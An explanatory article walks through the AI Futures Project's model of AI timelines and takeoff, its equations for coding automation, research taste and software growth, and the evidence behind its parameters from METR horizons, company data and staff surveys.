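The two-year delay comes partly from diminishing returns and partly from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research along the way. Half of the difference in those estimates comes from the interpolation bug, and the other half from the group's choice of a more optimistic method in the old model.

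Only part of the total change came from new measurements. The forecasters attribute 0.6 years of the first change to METR's 80% horizon growing more slowly than they had expected. They say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. In April 2025, someone with the same data could have moved the date by several years by including diminishing returns and experiment compute in the model.

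The old model's Monte Carlo simulation couldn't reveal this structural uncertainty. The new date is within the old model's 80% interval, which extended to 2039. But the new model gives only a 9% chance that the SC will arrive before the old model's median date.

Lifland had partly allowed for such problems by using his judgement to adjust his models' results. His final forecast in April 2025 was 2030, later than the median of either model, mainly because he expected factors outside the models to cause delays. In December, he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment.

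## How does the AI Futures Model work, step by step?

The AI Futures Model uses one set of equations to model both timelines and takeoff, from today's AI to superintelligence. It simulates a single leading AI company. At each step, it calculates how much coding the company's people and AIs can do, how many experiments this lets them run, how good they are at choosing experiments, and how much the company's software improves as a result.

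The AI Futures Project published the model as an interactive website, but some readers found it hard to see how the equations fit together. After discussing the model with its makers, one of these readers posted a compact list of the December 2025 version's equations and default values in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement.

### Compute and staff

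The simulation starts from forecasts of the company's total computing power and human staff. Growth in both may slow as the company runs into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruiting. The simulated AI doesn't affect these forecasts, because the model leaves out AI that designs chips or builds data centres.

In the model, the company divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training new AI, running experiments and running AI coders. When a reader asked why the model doesn't calculate the best division, a member of the team replied that it's unclear what "best" would mean. For example, a company that wanted the most capable AI possible by the end of the year should use all its compute for experiments at first, then switch it all to training on some date. That seemed to the team member an unnatural way to describe a real company.

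Training compute determines how capable the AI is, together with software efficiency:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

### How much coding gets done

The model treats the company's coding as a large number of tasks of varying difficulty. The share that AI can do depends on effective compute, E, through an S-shaped logistic curve:

share of tasks automated = A / (1 + e^(−k × (log E − midpoint)))

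The midpoint is the level of effective compute at which the curve is steepest, and k sets how steep it is. The curve's upper limit, A, is above 1, so the share reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. If A were exactly 1, people would always be better than AI at a few important tasks, and the AI Futures Project considers that unrealistic.

Once AI can do a task, it keeps getting more efficient at it:

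labour on a task = human labour + AI efficiency × compute spent on AI coders for that task

AI efficiency = starting efficiency × (E / E at which AI could first do the task)^slope

The simulation then assigns people and AI coders to tasks in whatever way gets the most coding done overall, and combines the tasks into one total:

coding labour = [average over all tasks of (labour on the task)^(−2)]^(−1/2)

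With an exponent of −2, doing more of one task does little to make up for neglecting another. Suppose AI does a share x of the tasks and the company has as much AI labour for them as it can use. The human coders all move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − x) times as many people as before. The formula then gives 1/(1 − x)^1.5 times the coding labour the company had without AI. Automating half of the tasks can therefore multiply coding labour by at most 2.8, and automating 90% by at most 32.

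### From code to experiments

Coders who work in parallel get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour. Extra experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. A constant-elasticity function, of the kind Whitfill and Wu used to study compute bottlenecks, combines the two:

experiments = [α × (experiment compute^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (coding labour^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

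The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to coding. The default for ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87.

METR (2026) describes the simpler case of an elasticity of exactly 1 as similar to the AI Futures Project's assumption. An elasticity of 0.87 gives almost the same results for modest increases in coding labour, but it limits what even unlimited coding can achieve.

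The next table shows how an increase in automation carries through both steps. It assumes that experiment compute stays fixed, that AI labour is plentiful on every automated task, and that coding and compute start with equal weight.

| Coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After the square root | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
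| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| All, with unlimited labour | No limit | No limit | 87 times |

Automating coding increases the number of experiments much less than it increases coding labour. The limit in the last row is also very far away, since even a trillion times as much coding labour would give only about 43 times as many experiments. The limit could be very different with other weights. According to the reader's summary, the forecasters' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

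### Choosing better experiments

Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The model sets the taste of the median human researcher at 1 and assumed in December that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment. The best researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so:

taste = 3.7^(standard deviations above the median / 3.1)

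An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute doubles. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, so the AI's taste grows as a power of effective compute:

AI taste = constant × E^m

Here m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. It was about 0.25 under the December default settings, so the AI's taste doubles with every four doublings of effective compute.

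The AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs that replaced the others. An AI with the taste of a median researcher raises that average by only about 12%, because the researchers it replaces were contributing less than half of the value. An AI that matches the best researcher raises the average about 3.4-fold, and from then on the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's.

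Because the model separates taste from coding, it can represent AIs becoming better researchers as well as more numerous. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same distinction, noting that automated research could speed up because each AI gets smarter, not only because there are more of them. Davidson and Houlden instead convert every improvement into an equivalent number of parallel workers, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit. METR's simpler timelines model doesn't treat taste as a separate skill.

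Research taste is also the part of the model that readers of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* questioned most. The person who posted the equations pointed out that top researchers set the direction for everyone else, so a plain average probably understates their importance. A team member replied that they had meant to change this but ran out of time. The same reader had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas 50 times as good, as the formula implies. A team member replied that the full model also has a ceiling on taste, and that the formula is a good approximation around the human range. The formula therefore has no direct support far above human ability, where the model simulates the fastest progress.

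Another reader objected that researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and that this judgement, or taste, goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI's taste would then depend on how many experiments the company can run. In the model, it depends only on effective compute, so an AI can acquire extraordinary taste even if the company has run few experiments. If the objection is right, a shortage of experiment compute would slow takeoff more than it does in the model.

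### Back to effective compute

The last two steps multiply experiments by taste and apply the growth law for ideas:

research effort = taste × experiments

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The growth law usually has an exponent on research input to represent researchers getting in each other's way. The model leaves it out because the formula for experiments already includes that effect. With β at its December median of about 0.315, the company needs about 24% more research effort to keep software growing at the same rate each time software efficiency doubles.

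Higher software efficiency then raises effective compute, which increases the share of coding tasks that AI can do, its efficiency at those tasks and its research taste. In the model, better AI speeds up research only in these three ways.

The same equations apply throughout the simulation, but the modellers divide it into three stages because different parts of the loop limit progress at different times.

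### Stage 1: to the Automated Coder

At first, human coding labour is the scarce resource. People must do every task that AI can't, and under the averaging formula, these tasks limit how much the others contribute. Experiment compute and human judgement also limit the company at this stage, but automating more of the coding still clearly helps.

To simulate this stage, the modellers need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. In December they estimated it from METR's time horizon, using a procedure that a team member described in the forum discussion. They first simulated progress without AI help, to convert the release dates of past models into levels of effective compute. This gave them a relationship between effective compute and the time horizon, which they extended until the horizon was long enough for an AC. Finally, they adjusted the logistic curve so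 that it reached 100% at that level of effective compute and matched their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

The time horizon has no other role in the model, so one reader was surprised that changing how quickly the horizon's doublings get easier also changed the length of takeoff. Takeoff lasted 2.7 years when each doubling was 10% easier than the last, and over four years when all doublings were equally hard. A team member suspected that takeoff slowed because the AC arrived later, when the company's compute was growing more slowly. To check, he delayed the AC to around the start of 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff took four years and two months both times. He added that a later AC makes the automation curve less steep, which could also slow takeoff.

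A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update asked a more basic question about this stage. If AI makes programmers many times faster, why could the company do without them, given that multiplying the output of zero programmers still gives zero?

In the median case, coding is 32 times faster when the AC arrives. Under the formula for coding labour, that speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the tasks, because otherwise the human coders would slow the work too much. AI's ability to do the last 10% is an assumption built into the logistic curve. The curve is smooth and rises past 100%, so AI that can do most of the tasks needs little further progress to do the rest. Someone who thinks the last few tasks are different in kind could accept the 32-fold speed-up and still expect the company to keep its programmers for a long time.

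Under this formula, an AI can make coders 32 times as productive but, working alone, produce only as much as they do without it. An AC working alone has to do every task, so the tasks it does worst limit its total output. When people are available, they can concentrate on those tasks.

### Stage 2: from coding to research

Once the AC arrives, coding labour is plentiful. As the table of automation levels shows, even very large further increases in coding labour would let the company run only a few times as many experiments, so experiment compute becomes the main bottleneck. The company also still relies on human judgement to decide what to try. Stage 2 ends when the AI's research taste matches that of the best human, making it a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

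The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. Going from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's requires nearly quadrupling it. With m at 0.25, this takes between seven and eight doublings of effective compute, roughly a 200-fold increase. An AI that already has excellent taste when it becomes an AC can skip most of this increase.

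The model doesn't have to produce the milestones one after another, because taste also improves throughout stage 1. Kokotajlo spot-checked his own settings and found that in May 2030 AI multiplies coding labour by about ten, after taking the square root, and already has the taste of the median researcher at an AI company. He thought this sounded about right.

### Stage 3: from research to superintelligence

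After the SAR arrives, the company no longer needs human researchers. Extra coding labour makes less and less difference, and the supply of experiment compute follows a forecast the modellers chose in advance. The AI can speed up research further mainly by choosing better experiments.

The first milestone in this stage is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median one. This puts it about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, which the formula converts to about 50 times the median researcher's taste. Reaching it from the SAR takes almost four doublings of taste, or about 15 doublings of effective compute. The simulation also tracks when the AI would match or exceed people at cognitive work in general, but this depends on the modellers' very rough conversion from research ability to general ability.

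In the fastest simulated takeoffs, superintelligence arrives a few months after the SAR, while in the slowest, the intelligence explosion stalls and the company has to wait for more chips.

### The taste-only singularity

To see which runs accelerate, the modellers ask what would happen if taste were the only thing that could improve. Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed and coding has stopped helping. Research effort is then proportional to taste, which is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power m. Putting this into the growth law gives:

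growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (software efficiency)^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, the AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth keeps accelerating. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. The general growth law has the same condition, with r, the returns to research, in place of m/β. The December medians, 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, give a ratio of 0.79, below the threshold of 1.

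The AI Futures Project describes the result with a different number, b, which is how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes relative to the one before. Taste has to double for this contribution to double. That takes 1/m doublings of software efficiency, each of which takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last, so:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the December medians, b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. In the model, b can't go below 0.5, which it approaches when ideas hardly get harder to find.

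The table shows how long it would take to get from the best human's taste to the superintelligent AI researcher's. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months, that only taste improves, and that taste has no ceiling.

| b | Where the value comes from | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The lowest the model allows | 11 months |
| 0.7 | The *AI 2027* takeoff model | 15 months |
| 1.0 | The threshold for acceleration | 23 months |
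| 1.2 | Median parameters in December 2025 | 30 months |

Over this stretch, takeoff takes twice as long with the new median as with the *AI 2027* value. The difference would become enormous later, because at 0.7 infinitely many doublings fit into 20 months. But a company can reach superhuman research ability long before then, which is one reason many runs without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly.

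Growing compute is another reason. Once coding labour is plentiful, experiments grow in proportion to experiment compute raised to the power 0.65. Training compute also improves the AI's taste directly. For software to grow steadily, these contributions and the contribution from better software have to balance the rising difficulty of finding ideas:

β × growth rate of software = m × (growth rate of software + growth rate of compute) + 0.65 × growth rate of compute

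With the December medians, software eventually grows about 13 times as fast as compute. This multiple is large because m and β are close together, so the AI's improving taste nearly offsets the difficulty of finding ideas, and even a modest supply of new chips speeds up software growth considerably. Progress can therefore speed up for years in a run where b is above 1, as long as the company keeps getting more chips. A ceiling on taste would reduce the multiple.

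### How fast were the simulated takeoffs?

Lifland's median parameters don't produce a taste-only singularity, but he was very uncertain about them. In 38% of his simulations, b was below 1, so successive doublings got faster. In 17%, b was below 0.7, so doublings sped up at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model.

The AI Futures Project reported that 26% of these runs went from AC to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. The reader who summarised the equations put the median time at about five years. Starting from superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than AC, 38% of runs reached superintelligence at least as fast as the median run of the *AI 2027* model, which took about a year. The share of runs with a taste-only singularity is also 38%, but that is a separate result.

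The new model's takeoffs are slower mainly because it estimates the strength of the loop differently. The *AI 2027* model used a crude value for r. The new one combines the gap between top and median researchers, the speed at which AI's taste improves, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The modellers had already estimated the gap between researchers for *AI 2027*, and they describe their new estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find as fairly aggressive. They conclude that most of the difference comes from their estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which they based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other tasks.

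The new model produces fewer very fast takeoffs than the *AI 2027* takeoff model, and also fewer very slow ones. The older model had a fixed supply of chips, so a run where doublings got slower could take decades. In the new model, the chip supply grows, which offsets some of the slowdown in such a run.

In the model's runs, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had a value of b below that of the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share in all runs. This correlation comes partly from the equations, in which a company that gains more from automation before the milestone also gains more from it afterwards. It also comes partly from the modellers' choice to make coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly together or slowly together. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that early takeoffs would be faster in reality.

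### Adding training runs

In the December version, a better algorithm made the company's AI more capable as soon as someone discovered it. The model calculated effective compute by multiplying training compute by the latest software efficiency, as if the company could retrain its AI continuously and without delay. Kokotajlo noted in December that he wanted to think more about bottlenecks of this kind, where one step has to wait for another no matter how much compute or labour the company has.

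The August 2026 version simulates the training of the company's leading AI, so software improvements take effect only after the company has trained a model that uses them. The idea came out of the AI Futures Project's work on *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Simulating training runs also lets the group estimate the effects of a policy that limits compute for AI development.

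The delay matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a training run takes three months and software efficiency doubles once a year. The company's AI then uses methods that are about 84% as efficient as the latest ones, and with m at 0.25, its taste is only 4% worse than it would be without the delay. If software efficiency instead doubles every month, it doubles three times during a single run, so the AI uses methods one-eighth as efficient as the latest ones and its taste is about 40% worse.

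As the loop speeds up, training time limits it more. This prevents progress from becoming infinite in simulations with a taste-only singularity, for the reason Ord gave in his analysis of generation times. Takeoff can still be very fast if training runs are short or each one brings a large improvement.

The AI Futures Project found that the change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's parameters. It also took the omission as a warning that the model might lack similar delays that nobody on the team has thought of. The December model had been public for months and several people had examined its equations closely, yet it allowed an AI to benefit from discoveries that nobody had trained it to use.

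### Other changes in August

The modellers also changed how they estimate the effective compute that an AC requires. The coding part of the model has three unknowns: how much AI speeds up coding today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how much effective compute an AC requires. The forecasters estimate today's speed-up directly and now have three ways to set the compute requirement for an AC.

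The forecasters can still extrapolate the time horizon to the length they think an automated coder (AC) needs. They can do the same with the revenue of the leading AI company, which the model treats as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their preferred method, they estimate how long coding uplift minus 1, the gain from AI, currently takes to double. This estimate determines the shape of the automation curve, and the equations then give the level at which the AC arrives. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results into one forecast.

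A smaller correction concerns today's rate of AI progress, which the modellers had assumed was the rate human researchers would achieve alone, because that trajectory is easier to simulate. As AI starts to help noticeably, this assumption makes the AC look closer than it is. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year while effective compute grows 20-fold, but effective compute would have grown only 15-fold without AI's help. The 15-fold figure implies that ten more doublings require about 8,300 times as much effective compute, when they actually require about 21,700 times as much. Because the simulation includes AI's help, it grows effective compute 20-fold a year and reaches the 8,300-fold increase in about 3.0 years, instead of the correct 3.3 years for ten doublings.

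Lifland also raised his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much better top researchers are than median ones, after seeing preliminary results from an unpublished test of research taste. Because m is proportional to the first estimate and to the logarithm of the second, we can roughly calculate how the change affects b. The table also applies this calculation to the estimates of Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, another forecaster on the team. It keeps β at its December median for everyone, so the last column shows only the effect of the taste parameters and isn't any forecaster's own result.

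| Estimates | Speed at which AI taste improves | Top researcher relative to median | Resulting b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Lifland's revision removes about two-thirds of the slowdown between doublings, and the other two forecasters' estimates are on the accelerating side of the threshold. Of the two August changes, the higher taste parameters make self-sustaining acceleration more likely, while the simulated training runs limit how fast it can go.

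## What are the parameters anchored on?

Some inputs to the AI Futures Model come from measurements, some from projections of past trends, and the rest from the forecasters' judgement. The table groups the main inputs by source and gives their August 2026 values from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Today's capability and its growth | 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rising 15 points a year | Measured on benchmarks |
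| Growth of the leading company's revenue | 5- to 7-fold a year | Measured at 10-fold, then lowered by judgement |
| Future computing power and staff | A forecast for each year | Extrapolated |
| Time for the gain from AI coding help to double | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Extrapolated from staff surveys, then lengthened by judgement |
| Coding uplift today | 2 (Kokotajlo) | Guessed, from evidence between 1.04 and 4 |
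| Coding uplift when the Automated Coder arrives | 20 (Kokotajlo) | Guessed, starting from the full model's 32 |
| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | 2.3 to 3 | Guessed, partly from an unpublished test |
| Top researchers' taste relative to the median | 4 to 4.35 | Guessed, partly from the same test |

The extrapolated inputs can also go out of date. By August, the forecasters had not revised their projections of computing power since December, although Halstead had come to expect more spending on AI.

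The compute requirement for an Automated Coder (AC) has three anchors: the time horizon, coding uplift and the leading company's revenue. Nobody has built an AC, so using each anchor also requires a judgement about what its value will be when an AC arrives.

### Time horizons

METR's tasks include the research-engineering problems of RE-Bench, about a hundred problems in software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and some quick computer tasks, according to Benjamin Todd's guide to the method. Each AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to find the task length at which the AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time.

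*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that an AI fails to find the limit of its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed that METR was serious in calling the results very noisy. Stronger models will make the problem worse until METR adds harder tasks.

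Even with a precise measurement, forecasters wouldn't know when to expect an AC, because nobody knows what horizon it would have. Lifland and his co-authors aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and points out that there are no figures for 95% or 99%, which matter more if an AI has to work without people.

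The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that the best public models of March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results an AI can easily check. That is around 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks. An AI can write its own tests for this kind of work and keep fixing the program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

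Greenblatt tried this on two very large software projects, and his agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On an AI research problem that was already well optimised, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which ones to pursue. Greenblatt thought the horizon was two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from an AI company's work than on METR's tasks.

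### Horizons inside the companies

In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that the difference is much larger. He starts from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI, then compares the horizons this predicts with data on how well AI does at real work inside OpenAI and Google.

Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The rule of thumb gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had already raised the 16-minute figure to allow for researchers giving the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools it uses. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied, so the gap is widening.

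OpenAI has published the data in two reports, one of which, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains the method. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

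OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for agents working on their own, which are enough for a rough check of Naam's argument. The last two columns of the table come from placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing a curve like METR's through the two points.

| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
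|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success agrees with Naam's. This is partly luck, since there are only two points and 16 minutes is far outside the range they cover. The table also supports his claim about slow growth, but only at 80%. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend.

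A comparison with the ECI gives a similar result. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published on the technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, horizons should have grown 3.8-fold between March and October. OpenAI's agents therefore became much better at long tasks, roughly as the benchmarks would suggest, but remained unreliable at short ones.

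Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In August to October, they succeeded at 43% of the work of building research infrastructure, compared with 69% of communication tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An AC has to do all of a company's coding, and some of the lowest scores are for coding.

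Google's data cover a single period, so Naam's claim about growth depends on OpenAI's data alone. But the headings of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) are consistent with his general view. One is "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next states that parts of the work are being automated while people remain involved.

### How much does the gap matter?

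Much of the 33-fold gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR times skilled generalist programmers, who are often new to the code they are working on. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for people who know the company's code, a ten-hour METR task and a one-hour OpenAI task could be equally difficult. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate.

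The forecasters had also allowed for such a gap. In April 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need a horizon of only six months on a company's real tasks, but he set the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks, a 20-fold allowance. Increasing it to 33-fold would add less than one doubling, or about three months at the doubling times he was using.

Slow growth would be harder for the forecasters to accommodate. If the 80% horizon on real work had risen from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, it would take more than a year and a half to double at that rate. An AC might then be decades away, unless growth sped up or AIs could make up for their unreliability by checking one another's work.

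It's unclear how far to trust the slow trend, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks they choose. The bias could also go the other way. If people do the easy 15-minute jobs themselves in a batch, or give an agent only the 15-minute jobs they have already failed at, the success rate on short tasks will stay low even as the agents improve.

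Naam's argument also concerns what AI can finish alone. METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that AI can speed up research while still needing a lot of help. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with the time horizon by August and now give more weight to an anchor that depends on how much AI helps people at work.

### Coding uplift

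A coding uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. If the gain doubles at a constant pace, then:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimate of today's uplift is 2, which is a gain of 1. He estimates that uplift will be 20 when an AC arrives, which is a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, an AC would arrive in May 2028.

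This three-parameter model leaves out several parts of the full model, such as changes in the growth of compute and a shorter doubling time as the AC gets close. Lifland and his co-authors report that the two models give similar results. The advantage of the simple version is that anyone can see what each input does.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
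| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | 4.25 | March 2030 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Of the three inputs, the required uplift matters least. Nobody has observed an AC, and the figure of 32 comes from the AI Futures Model's formula for combining coding tasks. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the formula doesn't account for people using AI on tasks it does less efficiently than they would. An error this large moves the date by only about four months. The other two inputs can move it by a year or two, and the evidence for them is contradictory.

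### Trials and surveys

The best-controlled evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced open-source developers did real tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed with AI, but their actual uplift was 0.84. Kokotajlo's formula can't use an uplift like that because there is no gain to double. However, the trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, and people who know a project extremely well have less to gain from help.

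METR's February 2026 update estimated an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these estimates were too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The estimates were also at least six months old when he used them. If the gain above 1 doubles every five months, an uplift of 1.2 in February would have grown to about 1.5 by August.

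The April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff is at the other extreme, with answers whose geometric mean was 4. Kokotajlo also considered an intermediate figure, Greenblatt's private estimate that AI multiplied AI research labour as a whole by 1.7, which would make the figure for coding alone somewhat higher. Kokotajlo's own estimate of 2 is a compromise between sources that measure different groups of people in different ways.

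Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used an earlier staff survey as evidence that the company's AI couldn't yet automate research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it covered too few people, offered answers that were too coarse and framed its questions badly. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The April survey was separate, but it too depended on staff judging their own productivity.

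### Does a constant bias cancel out?

Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this has little effect on the estimated doubling time unless the bias has been growing. In the surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He chose 5 months partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that the gain was growing more slowly.

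The argument works if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor. If they always report twice the true gain, for example, the true gain also rose twelvefold. But people could instead exaggerate their speed by a constant factor. The developers in METR's trial believed they were about 1.5 times as fast as they were. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their true uplift went from 0.84 to 2.7. AI would have slowed them down at first and later sped them up considerably, and the gain would have no doubling time over this period because it started below zero.

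The surveys therefore give reasonable evidence that AI help has increased a lot, but weak evidence about how fast the gain doubles. If Kokotajlo had taken both the level and the corrected growth rate from the surveys, his formula would have given an AC date of May 2027. With an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of ten months, it would have given early 2032.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply the value of each person by about 1.7. The equivalent speedup would be smaller, because adding people to a team helps less than making the existing team faster.

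This question is also close to the definition of an AC, an AI good enough at coding that a company would give up all of its software engineers before it gave up AI coding help. Infobae describes another OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. If OpenAI repeats these surveys, forecasters could follow progress towards the AC without converting it into hours or speed-ups, though the answers would still be opinions about a hypothetical trade.

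### Revenue

The third anchor extrapolates the past relationship between revenue and the ECI, in which revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has just built an AC, and the model converts that revenue to a capability level.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AC corresponds to 20 times today's revenue. Revenue would reach that level in about 16 months if it kept growing tenfold a year, in 20 months at sixfold, and in almost 33 months at threefold. Lifland and his co-authors expect growth to slow soon, so they use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year, even though Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

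The forecast links revenue to capability instead of extrapolating it over time, so it changes if data centre construction slows or AI starts to speed up its own development. Revenue is also easier to measure than uplift, because companies count it in dollars.

The link between revenue and capability is weak, though. A company can earn more from the same AI by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers or by charging a higher margin, and it can earn less from a better AI if competitors cut their prices. It could also build an AC and use it only internally, where it would bring in no direct revenue. The forecasters know about most of these problems and try to allow for them when they choose their growth rate.

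Marcus objects to extrapolating revenue at all. He called a projection that Anthropic would earn $2 trillion in 2030 an example of the "trillion pound baby fallacy": a baby that doubles its weight in a few months won't keep doubling it until it weighs a trillion pounds. This is a better argument against the 2030 projection than against the anchor, which only has to hold until the AC arrives. But revenue growth could slow before then, and the slowdown might reflect customers' budgets more than whether AI can replace programmers.

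The required revenue is also a guess with little theory behind it. For uplift, the AI Futures Model has a formula that connects an AC with a particular speed-up, even if the formula is wrong. No similar formula connects an AC with a sum of money. An AI that does 80% of the coding at thousands of companies could earn far more than one that does all the coding at a single company.

### Do the anchors confirm one another?

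All three methods gave similar dates for the AC. Lifland and his co-authors found this surprising and somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast as a result. He says he guessed the parameters without working out in his head what dates they would produce.

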